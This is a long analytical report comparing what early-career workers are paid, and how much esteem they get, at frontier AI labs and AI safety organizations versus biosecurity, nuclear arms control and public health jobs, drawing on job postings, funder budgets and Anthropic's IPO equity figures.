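# Pay and Prestige in Early-Career Choices Between AI and Other Catastrophic Risks

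## The fields, the employers and the question

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, up to human extinction. The usual examples are an engineered pandemic, a nuclear war and the loss of human control over advanced AI. Someone starting a career to reduce these risks can work on AI, on biosecurity, on nuclear arms control or in public health. These fields differ considerably in what they pay beginners and in how much beginners' friends admire the choice. AI often pays more, and in some circles it is also more admired. People disagree about whether this draws beginners into the wrong jobs.

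Suppose a graduate has just finished a master's degree in computational biology. She writes good code, wants to work on catastrophic risk, and has two job offers. One is from a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models; Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best known. The other is from a nonprofit that sequences genetic material from sewage to catch outbreaks early and needs someone to find the warning signs in the data. The lab pays far more, but fewer people have the training the nonprofit needs. She thinks AI and pandemics are both real dangers and has no firm view on which is worse.

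She might take the lab job because she has come to think AI is the greater danger, or because of the money or the friends. An onlooker could not tell which, and she might not be sure herself. Many other early-career people (roughly, those in their first five years of professional work, counting graduate study and paid fellowships) face a similar choice. The question is whether pay and prestige are moving people like her into AI when they would do more good elsewhere.

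In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Bharat Chandar and Frazier (2026) describe friends and colleagues leaving Stanford, the University of Texas and other universities for the labs, and worry that society will lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build. In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a lab's safety team listed high pay and status among the attractions, but thought it a shame that "incentive gradients suck everyone into working at the same places". The researcher would still rather see the labs full of such people than of status-climbers who care less about the mission. Both pieces concern choices between employers within AI, so they are evidence of a pull toward the labs but not of a loss to biosecurity.

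### The four kinds of work

In AI, the alternative to a frontier lab is an AI safety organization, meaning a nonprofit or public body that studies or reduces AI risks and does not sell frontier models. The career adviser 80,000 Hours suggests many of them in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023). METR and Apollo Research test models for dangerous capabilities. Think tanks such as RAND and the Centre for the Governance of AI work on policy, and governments run their own bodies, including the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Beginners can also enter through fellowships and residencies, which pay them a stipend or cover their costs while they do their first real work. Most of the programs in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), which covers routes for people outside the usual academic and lab pipelines, require neither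 a PhD nor earlier publications in machine learning.

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, including deliberate ones. It includes laboratory science, protective equipment, germ-killing light for public spaces, early-warning systems of the kind the graduate would help build, and a lot of policy work. According to 80,000 Hours' *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity*, national governments are the main actors because they have a near-monopoly on tools such as intelligence, diplomacy and regulation. They may also be wary of hiring foreign nationals for security work, which closes some of these jobs to some people whatever the salary. Universities, think tanks, companies and small nonprofits employ the rest. A doctorate helps but isn't required. Neither Cassidy Nelson nor Georgia Ray had one when their research contributed to the Apollo Program for Biodefense,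 a set of recommendations that helped influence the Biden administration's priorities.

The routes into biosecurity and AI overlap. At least four of the eight fellowships that 80,000 Hours recommends to people entering biosecurity are biology tracks within broader AI safety programs or deal with the intersection of AI and biology. In *Biosecurity Strategy*, written for BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, Scharfman and Strahle (2026) argue that biosecurity interventions exist but the field lacks teams to research, prioritize and deploy them.

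Nuclear arms control covers the treaties, diplomacy and policy research that aim to limit the number of nuclear weapons and prevent their use. Governments employ the negotiators and many of the technical experts, while a small set of nonprofits, most visibly in Washington, employs analysts and advocates. The best-known way into those nonprofits is the Scoville Peace Fellowship (2025), which places recent graduates with one of about two dozen organizations for six to nine months. It has made only 226 awards since 1987, or about six a year, but it can lead to senior jobs. The executive director and the policy director of the Arms Control Association, one of the host organizations, are both former fellows.

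Public health is by far the largest of the four fields, and most of it has nothing to do with global catastrophe. Local and national health agencies, hospitals, universities and the World Health Organization hire beginners to track disease, run laboratories and manage vaccination. This work overlaps with biosecurity wherever the same surveillance or vaccine would also help against an engineered germ. 80,000 Hours points out that thousands of people already work on pandemics and that the world spends billions of dollars a year on them, mostly with natural outbreaks in mind. The organization thinks engineered pandemics are more likely to be catastrophic. Still, Donald Henderson used his post at the US Centers for Disease Control to form the global initiative that eradicated smallpox, and it is hard to think of a biosecurity career with a better result.

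### Who pays

Investors, and increasingly customers, fund the pay at frontier labs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the document a company files before selling shares to the US public, reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still holds $131 billion of it. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz explains that this loss came from revaluing notes as the share price rose, not from spending on staff and computers, and that Anthropic had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026.

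So a lab like this could pay salaries from its revenue. But lab employees receive part of their pay in shares or options, whose value to investors depends on the profits they expect. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have rarely been able to sell theirs. That may change at Anthropic, whose *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on November 17, provides for a public sale as soon as practicable after the registration takes effect.

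Nonprofits depend on donations, and in AI safety and biosecurity an unusually large share comes from one source. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, directs many people toward work on catastrophic risks. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell (2017), the funder began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reports that Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. A little over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, so Good Ventures provided roughly four-fifths of the total.

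The split between the two fields appears in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written after August 2026:

| Year | AI safety, security and field-building | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | on track for over $1 billion | over $150 million so far |

In both complete years, AI received between five and six times as much funding as biosecurity. Funding for the two fields grew at about the same pace, so the gap in dollars widened. Biosecurity funding is now expected to exceed its forecast. In a call for proposals with a May 2026 deadline, Coefficient Giving expected to direct over $100 million for the whole year. The same team also offers funding to individuals who want to move into the field. Funding is only a rough guide to the number of jobs, since AI research can spend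 heavily on computing, but a difference this large must affect how many jobs each field can offer.

Nuclear nonprofits have lost their largest foundation funder. The MacArthur Foundation gave the field roughly $100 million between 2015 and 2020, then wound down its nuclear program and closed it in 2024. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024) found in interviews that most of the long-established grantees were worried about whether they could carry on as before. A few grantees in a program for new entrants had noticed that women and people of color who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of a lack of funding and poor working conditions.

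Several of the remaining funders have formed a consortium, whose members include Carnegie Corporation of New York, Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge, according to Carnegie's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026). According to Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the consortium's first round drew nearly 500 applications and awarded $5.4 million, about 8% of the more than $68 million in proposals that the funders thought promising. Carnegie also makes grants on its own. Its *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026) lists awards to twenty organizations, including funding for an accelerator program for new nuclear security professionals.

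The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on both nuclear and biological dangers, spent $23.2 million in 2025. It drew 47% of its revenue from individuals, 31% from foundations, 19% from corporations and 3% from non-US governments, and it refuses US government money (NTI, 2026). Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new AI safety organization. That is nearly seven times what NTI spent in 2025, though the grant presumably has to last several years.

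Taxpayers fund most of public health and the government work in the other fields. Legislatures set the budgets, and public employers usually pay by grade, so a department cannot simply double its offer to someone it badly wants. 80,000 Hours notes that even government AI institutes recruit at a disadvantage because they cannot match AI companies' pay. Some public bodies are also very small. Scharfman and Strahle put the international unit that supports the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, at four staff and $2.2 million a year.

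These sources of money would produce unequal pay whatever people believed about which risk is worse. Coefficient Giving (2025) explains that in both AI and biotechnology, the rewards for advancing a technology come quickly and go to the company that advances it, while the risks are uncertain and distant and fall on other people. A lab that trains a better model can sell access to it and share the proceeds with the people who built it, but nobody can charge for a pandemic that a stockpile of masks prevented. The graduate's lab offer would therefore exceed the nonprofit's even if every investor in the lab thought pandemics were the greater danger. The pay gap is between work with a paying customer and work without one, rather than between AI and biology, since a drug company can also sell what its scientists make.

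The argument has a limit, since a judgement about importance does play a part when a philanthropic funder gives AI safety five times what it gives biosecurity. Lab salaries also affect nonprofit pay indirectly, because Coefficient Giving encourages the grantees it believes in to budget for higher salaries to compete for talent.

### Advice to beginners

80,000 Hours, whose largest funder is Coefficient Giving, advises people on how to do good with their careers and runs a widely used job board. It has ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016. In April 2025 it announced that it would do little or no new research into careers unrelated to AI, in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can). It conceded that this would leave the other fields more neglected and suggested that someone else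 might start an advice service for biosecurity or nuclear security.

80,000 Hours still recommends biosecurity to people with a comparative advantage in it, such as a background in biology. By that standard, the graduate may well belong at the nonprofit, even though the adviser rates AI as the more pressing problem.

### Capability work and safety work

Someone worried about catastrophe can choose between two nearly opposite kinds of job in AI, capability work and safety work. Capability work makes AI systems more powerful. It includes training larger models and improving the algorithms, as well as selling the product and raising the money that pays for all this. Safety work tries to make the systems less likely to do harm, for instance by studying how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, or by protecting models from theft. 80,000 Hours judges that the overwhelming majority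 of roles at frontier labs, including those in marketing and human resources, speed up AI development, and that a minority aim directly at reducing the risks.

Some work both makes AI safer and advances it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, helps developers control what a model does. It also made models more useful and so arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours guesses that much research of this kind lowers risk on balance, but admits that it is very controversial which research does.

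Informed people also disagree about whether a worried person should ever take a capability job. 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects a wide range of answers from 11 people whose work the organization respects. One argued that because about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, one more researcher adds only a six-thousandth to that effort, while the skills and connections gained could matter far more to the small field of safety. 80,000 Hours is wary of this reasoning because people can use it to excuse almost anything. It adds that high salaries and fast hiring suggest the labs are short of talent, in which case an extra recruit does speed them up.

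The distinction matters for the choice between fields because the same employer hires for both kinds of work and offers the same kind of share grant. If the graduate joins a team that trains larger models, biosecurity loses a biologist without AI safety gaining anyone. Applicants do not always control which kind of work they end up doing. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that people who applied for risk-reducing roles try out for other ones. The number of young people entering AI is therefore a poor measure of how many are working to make it safe.

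### Three claims

Arguments about the pull of AI tend to run three claims together, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

One claim is that AI jobs pay more and carry more prestige, which researchers could in principle test by measuring offers and opinions. The pay gap is the difference in total compensation (salary, bonus and the yearly value of shares or options) between two jobs open to the same person. Prestige is the respect a job earns from the people whose opinion its holder cares about. 80,000 Hours lists "highly compensated and prestigious" among the advantages of work at AI labs, but the graduate's biology professors may not consider that work prestigious.

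Another is that pay and prestige change what people choose. The graduate might have gone to the lab even at equal pay. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety* lists money and status alongside better colleagues, access to unreleased models and a shorter route to influence over the systems that matter. Readers can't tell from such a list which item decided the choice, or whether any single one did.

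The last is that the changed choices do harm. Establishing that requires comparing the good these people do with the good they would have done in the jobs they turned down. The result is a misallocation if distributing the same people differently across the fields would do more good. Suppose that money did draw the graduate to the lab. If she joins a safety team and does work that the next applicant could not have done, and AI is by far the greater danger, then the pull of money did good. If she joins a product team and nobody reads the sewage data, that pull is much harder to defend. Whether the changed choices do harm depends on the size of each risk, which experts dispute, and on how many capable people each field already has.

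Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the next. A person who thinks AI is a far greater danger than any other can agree that pay influences career choices and be glad that it does. A field can also be short of people for reasons that have little to do with AI salaries. In AI safety and biosecurity, Coefficient Giving sees more promising projects than people to work on them, so anyone who leaves for a better offer from a lab could be hard to replace. The nuclear funders turned down most of the promising work brought to them, and that field lacks the money to employ people who already want to join it.

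## Pay at frontier AI labs and AI safety organizations

Outsiders can estimate cash salaries at frontier labs fairly well because California requires all but the smallest employers to include a salary range in job postings. These ranges do not have to include shares or options, which can be worth more than the salary. Estimates of total pay are therefore less reliable than the published salary figures.

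### How a lab puts an offer together

A lab first assigns the candidate a level, from new graduate to most senior engineer. The level sets one range for the salary and another for the share grant, and interviews, experience and rival offers determine where the candidate falls within them. OpenAI's posting for *Software Engineer, Observability* is typical. It lists a base salary of $266,000 to $445,000 plus "generous equity" of unspecified value.

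Equity comes in two common forms. An option is a right to buy a share later at the price on the day the option is granted, so it gains value only if the price rises. A share unit turns into a share. Both vest, which means the employee earns the grant gradually, usually over four years at American technology companies. An employee who leaves in the first year often gets nothing from the grant.

Suppose the computational biology graduate accepts a salary of $200,000 and shares worth $400,000 that vest evenly over four years. If the share price doesn't change, her total compensation is $300,000 a year. If the price doubles just after she signs, she gets $400,000 a year, and if it halves, she gets $250,000. If she leaves after one year, she keeps a quarter of the shares.

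### Starting pay

OpenAI's entry-level posting *Software Engineer, Applied Emerging Talent (2026)* offered a base salary of about $170,000, plus equity. The job was to work on the company's products, and the posting closed at the end of September 2025.

Beginners in research can earn much more. OpenAI's *Research Scientist / Research Engineer* (2026), posted in March, offered an early-career cohort a base of $295,000 plus equity. The two postings were six months apart, so a general rise in pay may account for some of the difference, but the research job was also much more selective. OpenAI designed it mainly for undergraduates and recent graduates who had proved themselves in "elite competitions and challenges", and planned to hire only a small number. They join as full-time staff and begin with a month of intensive training. Unless the graduate has that kind of record, such as a medal from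 a programming olympiad, the $170,000 job is the better guide to what OpenAI would offer her.

Other postings cover several levels. OpenAI's *Full-Stack Software Engineer, Applied Foundations* (2026), from May, offers $185,000 to $385,000 plus equity, and the bottom of that range is the relevant figure for a beginner.

Anthropic seems to advertise few engineering jobs for beginners. Zero G Talent's *Software Engineer at Anthropic*, an undated tally of 69 postings, sorts them into mid-level, senior and staff (the level above senior), with no junior tier. The typical mid-level posting listed pay of about $320,000 to $405,000.

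Levels.fyi, a website where employees report their own pay, tries to include the value of company shares. On March 20, 2026, its *Anthropic Salaries* page listed total compensation from $198,588 for a trust and safety worker, who deals with misuse of the product, to $759,413 for a software engineer. The lower figure is for a lower-paid occupation and may include experienced people, so it isn't a starting salary.

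Research is also a small part of what the labs are hiring for. In early March, it made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI, according to *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?* (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026). Sales and related work was the largest category at both, at 31% and 28%. These shares are only a rough guide to hiring, since one posting can lead to ten hires or none. Even so, a beginner who joins a lab will more often sell or support the product than study how to make it safe, and a researcher's salary is a poor guide to what sales and support jobs pay.

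### Why the medians disagree

Published medians for OpenAI software engineers' total compensation in 2026 range from about $600,000 to $800,000. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, puts average stock compensation alone at $1.5 million per employee. For about 4,000 employees, that totals about $6 billion.

The $1.5 million is a mean, which a few very large grants can pull far above what most people get. A median avoids this problem, but the published medians come largely from people who chose to report their pay, and nobody knows how well they represent the rest. People with impressive packages may be more willing to report them. The median can also rise without anyone getting a raise if a larger share of one month's reports comes from senior engineers.

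Shares are also hard to value before a company lists on a stock exchange. They have no daily market price, so people value them at whatever investors paid in the latest private deal. An engineer with a salary of $300,000 and a four-year grant worth $1.2 million when she joined would report $600,000 a year. If investors then pay two-thirds more per share, a colleague with the same salary and number of shares would report $800,000. Both reports are honest, but the $200,000 difference between them is as large as the difference between the published medians.

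A beginner can't rely on either median, because both include people several levels above her. She will learn more from the salary range in the job posting and the number of shares in the written offer.

### What Anthropic's staff held at the listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, and they began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, closing that day at $97.17. The sale let outsiders see clearly for the first time how much equity the staff of a frontier lab had built up.

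*The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average exercise price of $2.91, along with over 1.1 billion other equity awards. At the sale price of $83 a share, each option was worth about $80, so the options were worth roughly $144 billion and the other awards about $91 billion, for a total of $235 billion. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) reports almost the same total, $232 billion, or about $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

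Much larger totals appeared within days. Fore (2026), in *There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A*, gives $433 billion. Most of the disagreement disappears once the totals are set beside the people and the share price that each one assumes:

| Reported total | Whose holdings | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| $232 billion | Employees without the seven cofounders | $83.00 |
| Over $270 billion | Employees without the seven cofounders | $97.17 |
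| About $433 billion | Employees and the seven cofounders | $97.17 |

The cofounders held about $20 billion each at the sale price, enough to explain the jump to $433 billion. When the shares slipped to around $88, Fore put the combined holdings of staff and founders at closer to $350 billion, but scaling $433 billion down to that price gives about $392 billion. The same article's headline claim that staff gained $430 billion "overnight" is misleading, since more than a third of the money belongs to the founders and much of the total existed on paper before the listing.

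Counts of the people at Anthropic worth over $100 million are easier to reconcile. Hill, a firm that invests in private companies, estimated that 598 employees, excluding the founders, had passed that mark. Cameron rounds this to 600. CNBC's figure, which Fore repeats, was at least 400, which is compatible with Hill's. Both are outside estimates, because Anthropic has not published what each employee owns.

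Hill also estimated that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million. That is about half the staff, so the typical employee had something like $10 million, less than a quarter of the average. The average may itself be too high, because some of the options probably belong to former employees. Employees other than the founders could sell no more than 10% of their stock on the first day, and another 35% becomes available after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings.

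### Why a new hire does not get the same windfall

Most of this wealth came from the rise in the share price after people joined. An early employee granted $100,000 of shares at $2.91 each would have received about 34,000 shares, which would now be worth $3 million at $88 each. Someone who joins now with the same grant gets about 1,100 shares.

The newcomer would do equally well only if the share price rose thirtyfold again. The public sale valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, so the company would have to reach about $48 trillion, more than nine times Apple's current value. A lab can make up for only part of the difference by giving newcomers larger share grants.

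Unlike early staff, who for years had no public price or ready market for their shares, new hires get publicly traded stock. They also take on the ordinary risk of owning it. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and were around $88 four days later, so a grant priced at the opening would have lost about a fifth of its value. The $44 million average doesn't show what Anthropic pays beginners now, though it may well attract some of them. Fore notes that the company increasingly tries to hire people who are motivated by the work.

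### The superstar effect

The most famous AI salaries go to a handful of people. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), an essay from a group that studies trends in AI, estimates that pay ranges from around $50,000 for a postdoctoral researcher to over $30 million for a star at a frontier lab. The stars earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues.

Epoch AI argues that people who are paid ten times as much as others needn't be ten times as good. The economist Sherwin Rosen described a "superstar effect", in which small differences in ability produce large differences in pay. It occurs only when one person's work can reach a very large market and several less able people are a poor substitute for one better person.

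Sprinting meets both conditions: billions of people could watch Usain Bolt win the 100 meters at the 2012 Olympics, and no team of slower runners could have replaced him. He won by 0.12 seconds, and most people don't know who came second. A plumber can fix only one sink at a time, so even an excellent one can't serve a million customers. US labor statistics fit this pattern. Actors at the 90th percentile earn 4.2 times as much as the median actor, while for truck drivers the ratio is only 1.4.

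AI research has the same two features. Almost a billion people use ChatGPT, and a few models serve them all, so an improvement to one model reaches all its users at once. If a model brings in $20 billion a year and a slightly better researcher raises that by half a percent, the difference in talent is worth $100 million a year.

The second condition holds because computing power is scarce. Epoch AI imagines a lab that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A star researcher can get useful insights from three of them, and a very good researcher can get them from two. Hiring more very good researchers doesn't help much, because they tend to find the same two insights, so the lab will pay a great deal for someone who can find the third.

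Competition between the labs pushes pay up further. If a company believes that the winner will automate a large part of all human work, almost any improvement in its chances of winning seems worth paying for. Epoch AI connects this with the $100 million packages that Meta allegedly offered OpenAI researchers. It adds that such bidding could far exceed the research's value to society, much as stock traders spend fortunes to complete a trade slightly faster than their rivals.

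Epoch AI acknowledges several weak points in its argument. There is no good measure of researcher quality, so nobody can check how much of the pay gap comes from talent and how much from the size of the market. Star researchers also know the results of expensive experiments that their rivals haven't run, and many of them manage teams, both of which would raise their pay anyway. The labs may overestimate how much the best people matter. The premium also depends on stars being rare, because one more would add less if they were plentiful.

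The theory is much less convincing for starting pay. A new engineer usually maintains one part of a product, and if she turns the job down, another capable graduate can do it. The lab also has little evidence yet about whether she would find the third insight. Her salary probably depends more on ordinary competition for programmers, since big technology companies and trading firms want the same graduates.

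OpenAI's early-career research cohort may be an exception. The company pays $295,000 to students with outstanding competition records, which suggests it is betting that a few of them will become stars. Even so, stars earn many times more than these beginners.

### Salaries at AI safety organizations

AI safety organizations have no shares to offer, so their pay is easier to measure. US nonprofits must report the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff on Form 990, a public annual tax return. Returns from AI safety and effective altruism organizations for 2019 to 2023 show that many of these people were well paid, with the most common pay around $178,000 in 2023. Similar organizations could pay quite different amounts for equivalent work, as Redwood Research and FAR AI did.

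The returns are a poor guide to what beginners earned. Apart from officers and other key people, an organization has to list only its five best-paid employees, and only if they earn over $100,000, so most junior staff don't appear. The recorded salaries form a smooth curve that peaks well above $100,000, but this doesn't show that few lower-paid people are missing, because a list made up mostly of directors and senior researchers would have that shape whatever junior staff earned.

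Job postings show that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, has raised its salaries quickly. In 2024 it offered research scientists $158,000 to $365,000. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Research* later listed $250,000 to $450,000. By June 2026 METR (2026) was offering $285,548 to $503,116 for its main research job, and "much higher" for exceptional people. The bottom of the range had risen by about 80% in two years and the top by less than 40%, though the 2026 posting merged several kinds of research job into one.

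Some specialists can earn more. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics*, a job posting from late August 2026, offers $402,048 to $578,583 to people who will spend weeks inside frontier labs investigating incidents.

These are base salaries. METR's *Careers* describes its base salaries as "competitive with top AI labs", and the postings support this. The bottom of METR's research range is $100,000 above the bottom of OpenAI's range for full-stack engineers and close to what OpenAI's early-career researchers get. METR also matches employees' retirement contributions in full, up to 8% of salary.

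METR had 35 staff in August, and its founder, Beth Barnes, wanted a team many times that size, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider article. She said that METR could raise the money but was short of talent. Its president, Chris Painter, thought that clear regulation might persuade more lab employees to join, although they would get similar pay without the stock.

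METR could in theory pay even more cash to make up for not offering stock, but to stay independent it takes no funding from frontier AI companies or their employees, although it does accept computing power. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which could be worth over $100 billion, and METR's rule seems to bar it from taking any of that money while they work at Anthropic.

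Few beginners could get one of these salaries. METR wants its researchers to have research experience, and its infrastructure engineer role, which pays $285,548 to $428,581, requires at least eight years of professional work. Cyberforensics applicants must have handled severe security incidents from start to finish. METR also has only 35 staff, far fewer than the labs. Its salaries show that a well-funded nonprofit can match a lab's cash pay for experienced technical people, but not that a new graduate can expect similar pay at a typical safety organization.

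The MATS Residency is more attainable for a new graduate. MATS runs the largest training program for technical AI safety research, and its residency pays people $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own research for 6 to 24 months, according to cleverhack's listing. The program judges applicants by their work rather than their titles. But it takes at most 30 people a year, and they need their own serious research agenda, which most new graduates don't have.

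### Paid fellowships

Most beginners' first pay in AI safety is a stipend. The rates below come from cleverhack for the first three programs and from Anthropic for its own fellowship. The last column annualizes each stipend, though none is paid for a full year.

| Program | Stipend | Length | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $1,250 a week | 12 weeks | $15,000 | $65,000 |
| LASR Labs | £15,000 in all | 13 weeks | £15,000 | £60,000 |
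| Astra Fellowship | $8,400 a month | 5 months | $42,000 | about $101,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | $3,850 a week | 4 months | about $65,000 | about $200,000 |

The stipends are not quite comparable because some programs also cover living expenses. MATS provides catered meals and housing in Berkeley, where living is expensive, and LASR Labs adds food and travel support. Several programs also have separate budgets for the computing used in experiments, about $15,000 a month at Anthropic and $2,000 a week at MATS, but this money does not go to the fellow.

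Anthropic pays far more than the nonprofits for similar training, even allowing for the free housing. If paid for a full year, its stipend would exceed the $170,000 base salary of OpenAI's entry-level engineers. But fellows receive it for only four months and aren't promised a job afterwards.

The selective full-time programs accept roughly 3% to 10% of applicants, according to an estimate that cleverhack cites. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or a few dozen people. Formal qualifications matter less than those odds suggest. *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), a USC Viterbi careers notice for the cohort starting in January 2027, lists strong Python programming as the main technical requirement, so the graduate could reasonably apply.

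She would have to choose her track carefully, because the machine-learning systems and performance track looks closer to capability work than to safety work.

A fellowship can also lead into a lab. Over 35% of past fellows went on to work full-time on AI safety at Anthropic, and MATS fellows often move into lab jobs too. A beginner on a modest nonprofit stipend may therefore be a few months from a lab's salary and shares, so the stipend is a poor measure of what she expects to earn from choosing AI.

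## Pay in biosecurity, arms control and public health

Entry-level arms control jobs in Washington usually pay between $50,000 and $70,000 a year, and the employers have no equity to offer. Biosecurity jobs that need laboratory or computing skills pay more. The best-paid jobs for experts on dangerous pathogens are at frontier AI labs, which hire biologists to test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Washington, like California, requires employers to include salary ranges in job advertisements, so much of this information is public.

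### Arms control

The Scoville fellowship for recent graduates pays at a rate of $51,396 a year, according to *Scoville Peace Fellow*, the fellowship's notice for its fall 2026 class. It lasts six to nine months, so a fellow receives about $26,000 to $39,000, plus basic health insurance and the cost of traveling to Washington to start.

Permanent junior jobs pay slightly better. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank with about 250 staff, advertised a post on its nuclear program, *Program Coordinator and Research Assistant* (2026), at $55,000 to $65,000. In June 2026, the Federation of American Scientists advertised *Research and Program Associate, Nuclear Information Project* at $62,000 to $68,000 for someone with one to three years' experience, which could include internships. The project's staff track the world's nuclear arsenals using satellite images,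 archives and other open sources. The post is unionized and the salary range is only $6,000 wide, so even an excellent candidate probably can't negotiate much more.

Both jobs are about half research and half support work, such as workshops, budgets and filing. Support work is common in junior policy jobs, but it may put off someone who could be writing software all day elsewhere.

A few years' experience does not always raise pay. Also in June 2026, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation advertised for a *Senior Communications Associate*, a job listed as mid-level, at $55,000 to $60,000, which is less than the Federation pays its junior researcher. Pay is higher at the top of the larger organizations. In 2025 NTI offered $235,000 to $275,000 for a senior executive in nuclear policy, still less than the $295,000 base salary in OpenAI's small early-career research cohort.

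There are also few vacancies at any salary. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Career Opportunities* page listed no openings.

### Biosecurity nonprofits

NTI pays interns the same rates in its nuclear and biological programs. In summer 2026, it offered $18 an hour to undergraduates, $19.50 to master's students and $21 to doctoral students, without health insurance. A master's student working the minimum 30 hours a week for ten weeks would earn $5,850 and would have to find housing in or near Washington. The MATS stipend in AI safety is more than twice that student's weekly pay, and MATS also provides free housing.

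In April 2025, NTI offered $66,000 to $100,000 for a first or second permanent job on its biology team. The advertisement covered two job titles and asked for two to six years' experience, so the bottom of the range is the better guide for a beginner. That is about what the Federation of American Scientists pays for nuclear work. Starting pay in Washington policy jobs therefore differs little between biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

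Technical work pays better. SecureBio, in the Boston area, is the closest real match to the nonprofit that made our graduate an offer. Its Nucleic Acid Observatory checks nasal swabs and wastewater for new germs that could be spreading without obvious symptoms. SecureBio's early 2026 job posting, *Senior Research Associate*, offered $90,000 to $100,000 for preparing and sequencing the samples. Despite the title, the job required only a master's degree and two years of laboratory experience, which could be at a university.

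The graduate is better suited to the computing side. SecureBio's *Genomic Biosecurity Scientist* listed a salary of $110,000 to $140,000 in 2025 for a job investigating the sequencing results. She might start at or below the bottom of that range, so a reasonable guess at her nonprofit offer is about $100,000. That would be nearly double the Scoville rate for someone of about the same age.

Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on protective equipment and germ-killing light, pays on a similar scale. Its April 2025 advertisement, *Researcher/Senior Researcher*, listed a salary of $90,000 to $120,000. By July 2026 it was offering $122,000 to $165,000 for a program officer in respiratory protection, according to Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*. The second job involves giving out grants as well as doing research, so the two advertisements don't show how much pay rose for the same work.

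Some biosecurity employers now aim to pay more than typical nonprofit salaries. In November 2025, BlueDot Impact, which trains newcomers, advertised for a biosecurity specialist at $150,000 to $225,000 and described this as "not standard nonprofit rates". The job is in San Francisco, where BlueDot competes with AI companies for staff and where rent offsets part of the higher pay.

Coefficient Giving, the main funder, also pays well. In autumn 2025 it offered $134,804 to a program associate on its biosecurity team and $184,093 to a senior program associate. *Program Associate/Senior Program Associate, Biosecurity and Pandemic Preparedness* shows that these totals include an unconditional retirement contribution, which is $17,583 for the junior role. Someone choosing which biosecurity projects to fund can therefore earn more than the people who carry them out. This may help the funder choose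 well, but it also gives good scientists a reason to leave research.

Biosecurity probably pays technical staff more than arms control does because its staff can more easily find jobs in industry. A drug company can use someone who sequences viruses, and almost any company can use a programmer, but few businesses need an expert on treaty verification. Biosecurity funding is also growing, while nuclear nonprofits are competing for less money.

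### What the labs pay biologists

Biologists at frontier labs write questions to test whether a model would help a malicious user grow or spread a dangerous germ. They also help engineers build filters that block harmful answers while letting legitimate researchers work. SecureBio does some of the same testing from outside. Around August 2026, it was offering $180,000 to $245,000 for a senior software engineer to build the systems that run these tests, according to Effective Altruism's board.

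The labs advertise several kinds of biosecurity jobs. OpenAI's *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* looks for ways an attacker could misuse a model and manages a program that pays outside researchers for finding weaknesses. OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* decides how much help models should give biologists. Anthropic's *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)*, from July 2025, builds systems that detect attempts to make biological or chemical weapons. A year later, Anthropic (2026) was looking for life scientists to design tests and safeguards. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports the salary for a researcher in biological and chemical risks at OpenAI.

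| Employer | Job | Advertised salary | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio, on Effective Altruism's board | Senior engineer, AI testing | $180,000–245,000 | Senior software engineer |
| OpenAI | Biosafety red teaming specialist | $158,400–320,000 | At least 8 years' technical experience |
| OpenAI | Biosecurity policy manager | $261,000–290,000 | At least 7 years, or equivalent depth |
| OpenAI, in Axios | Biological and chemical risk researcher | $295,000–445,000 | Specialist in these risks |
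| Anthropic, 2025 | Biological and chemical research scientist | $280,000–340,000 | Deep expertise, plus machine learning |
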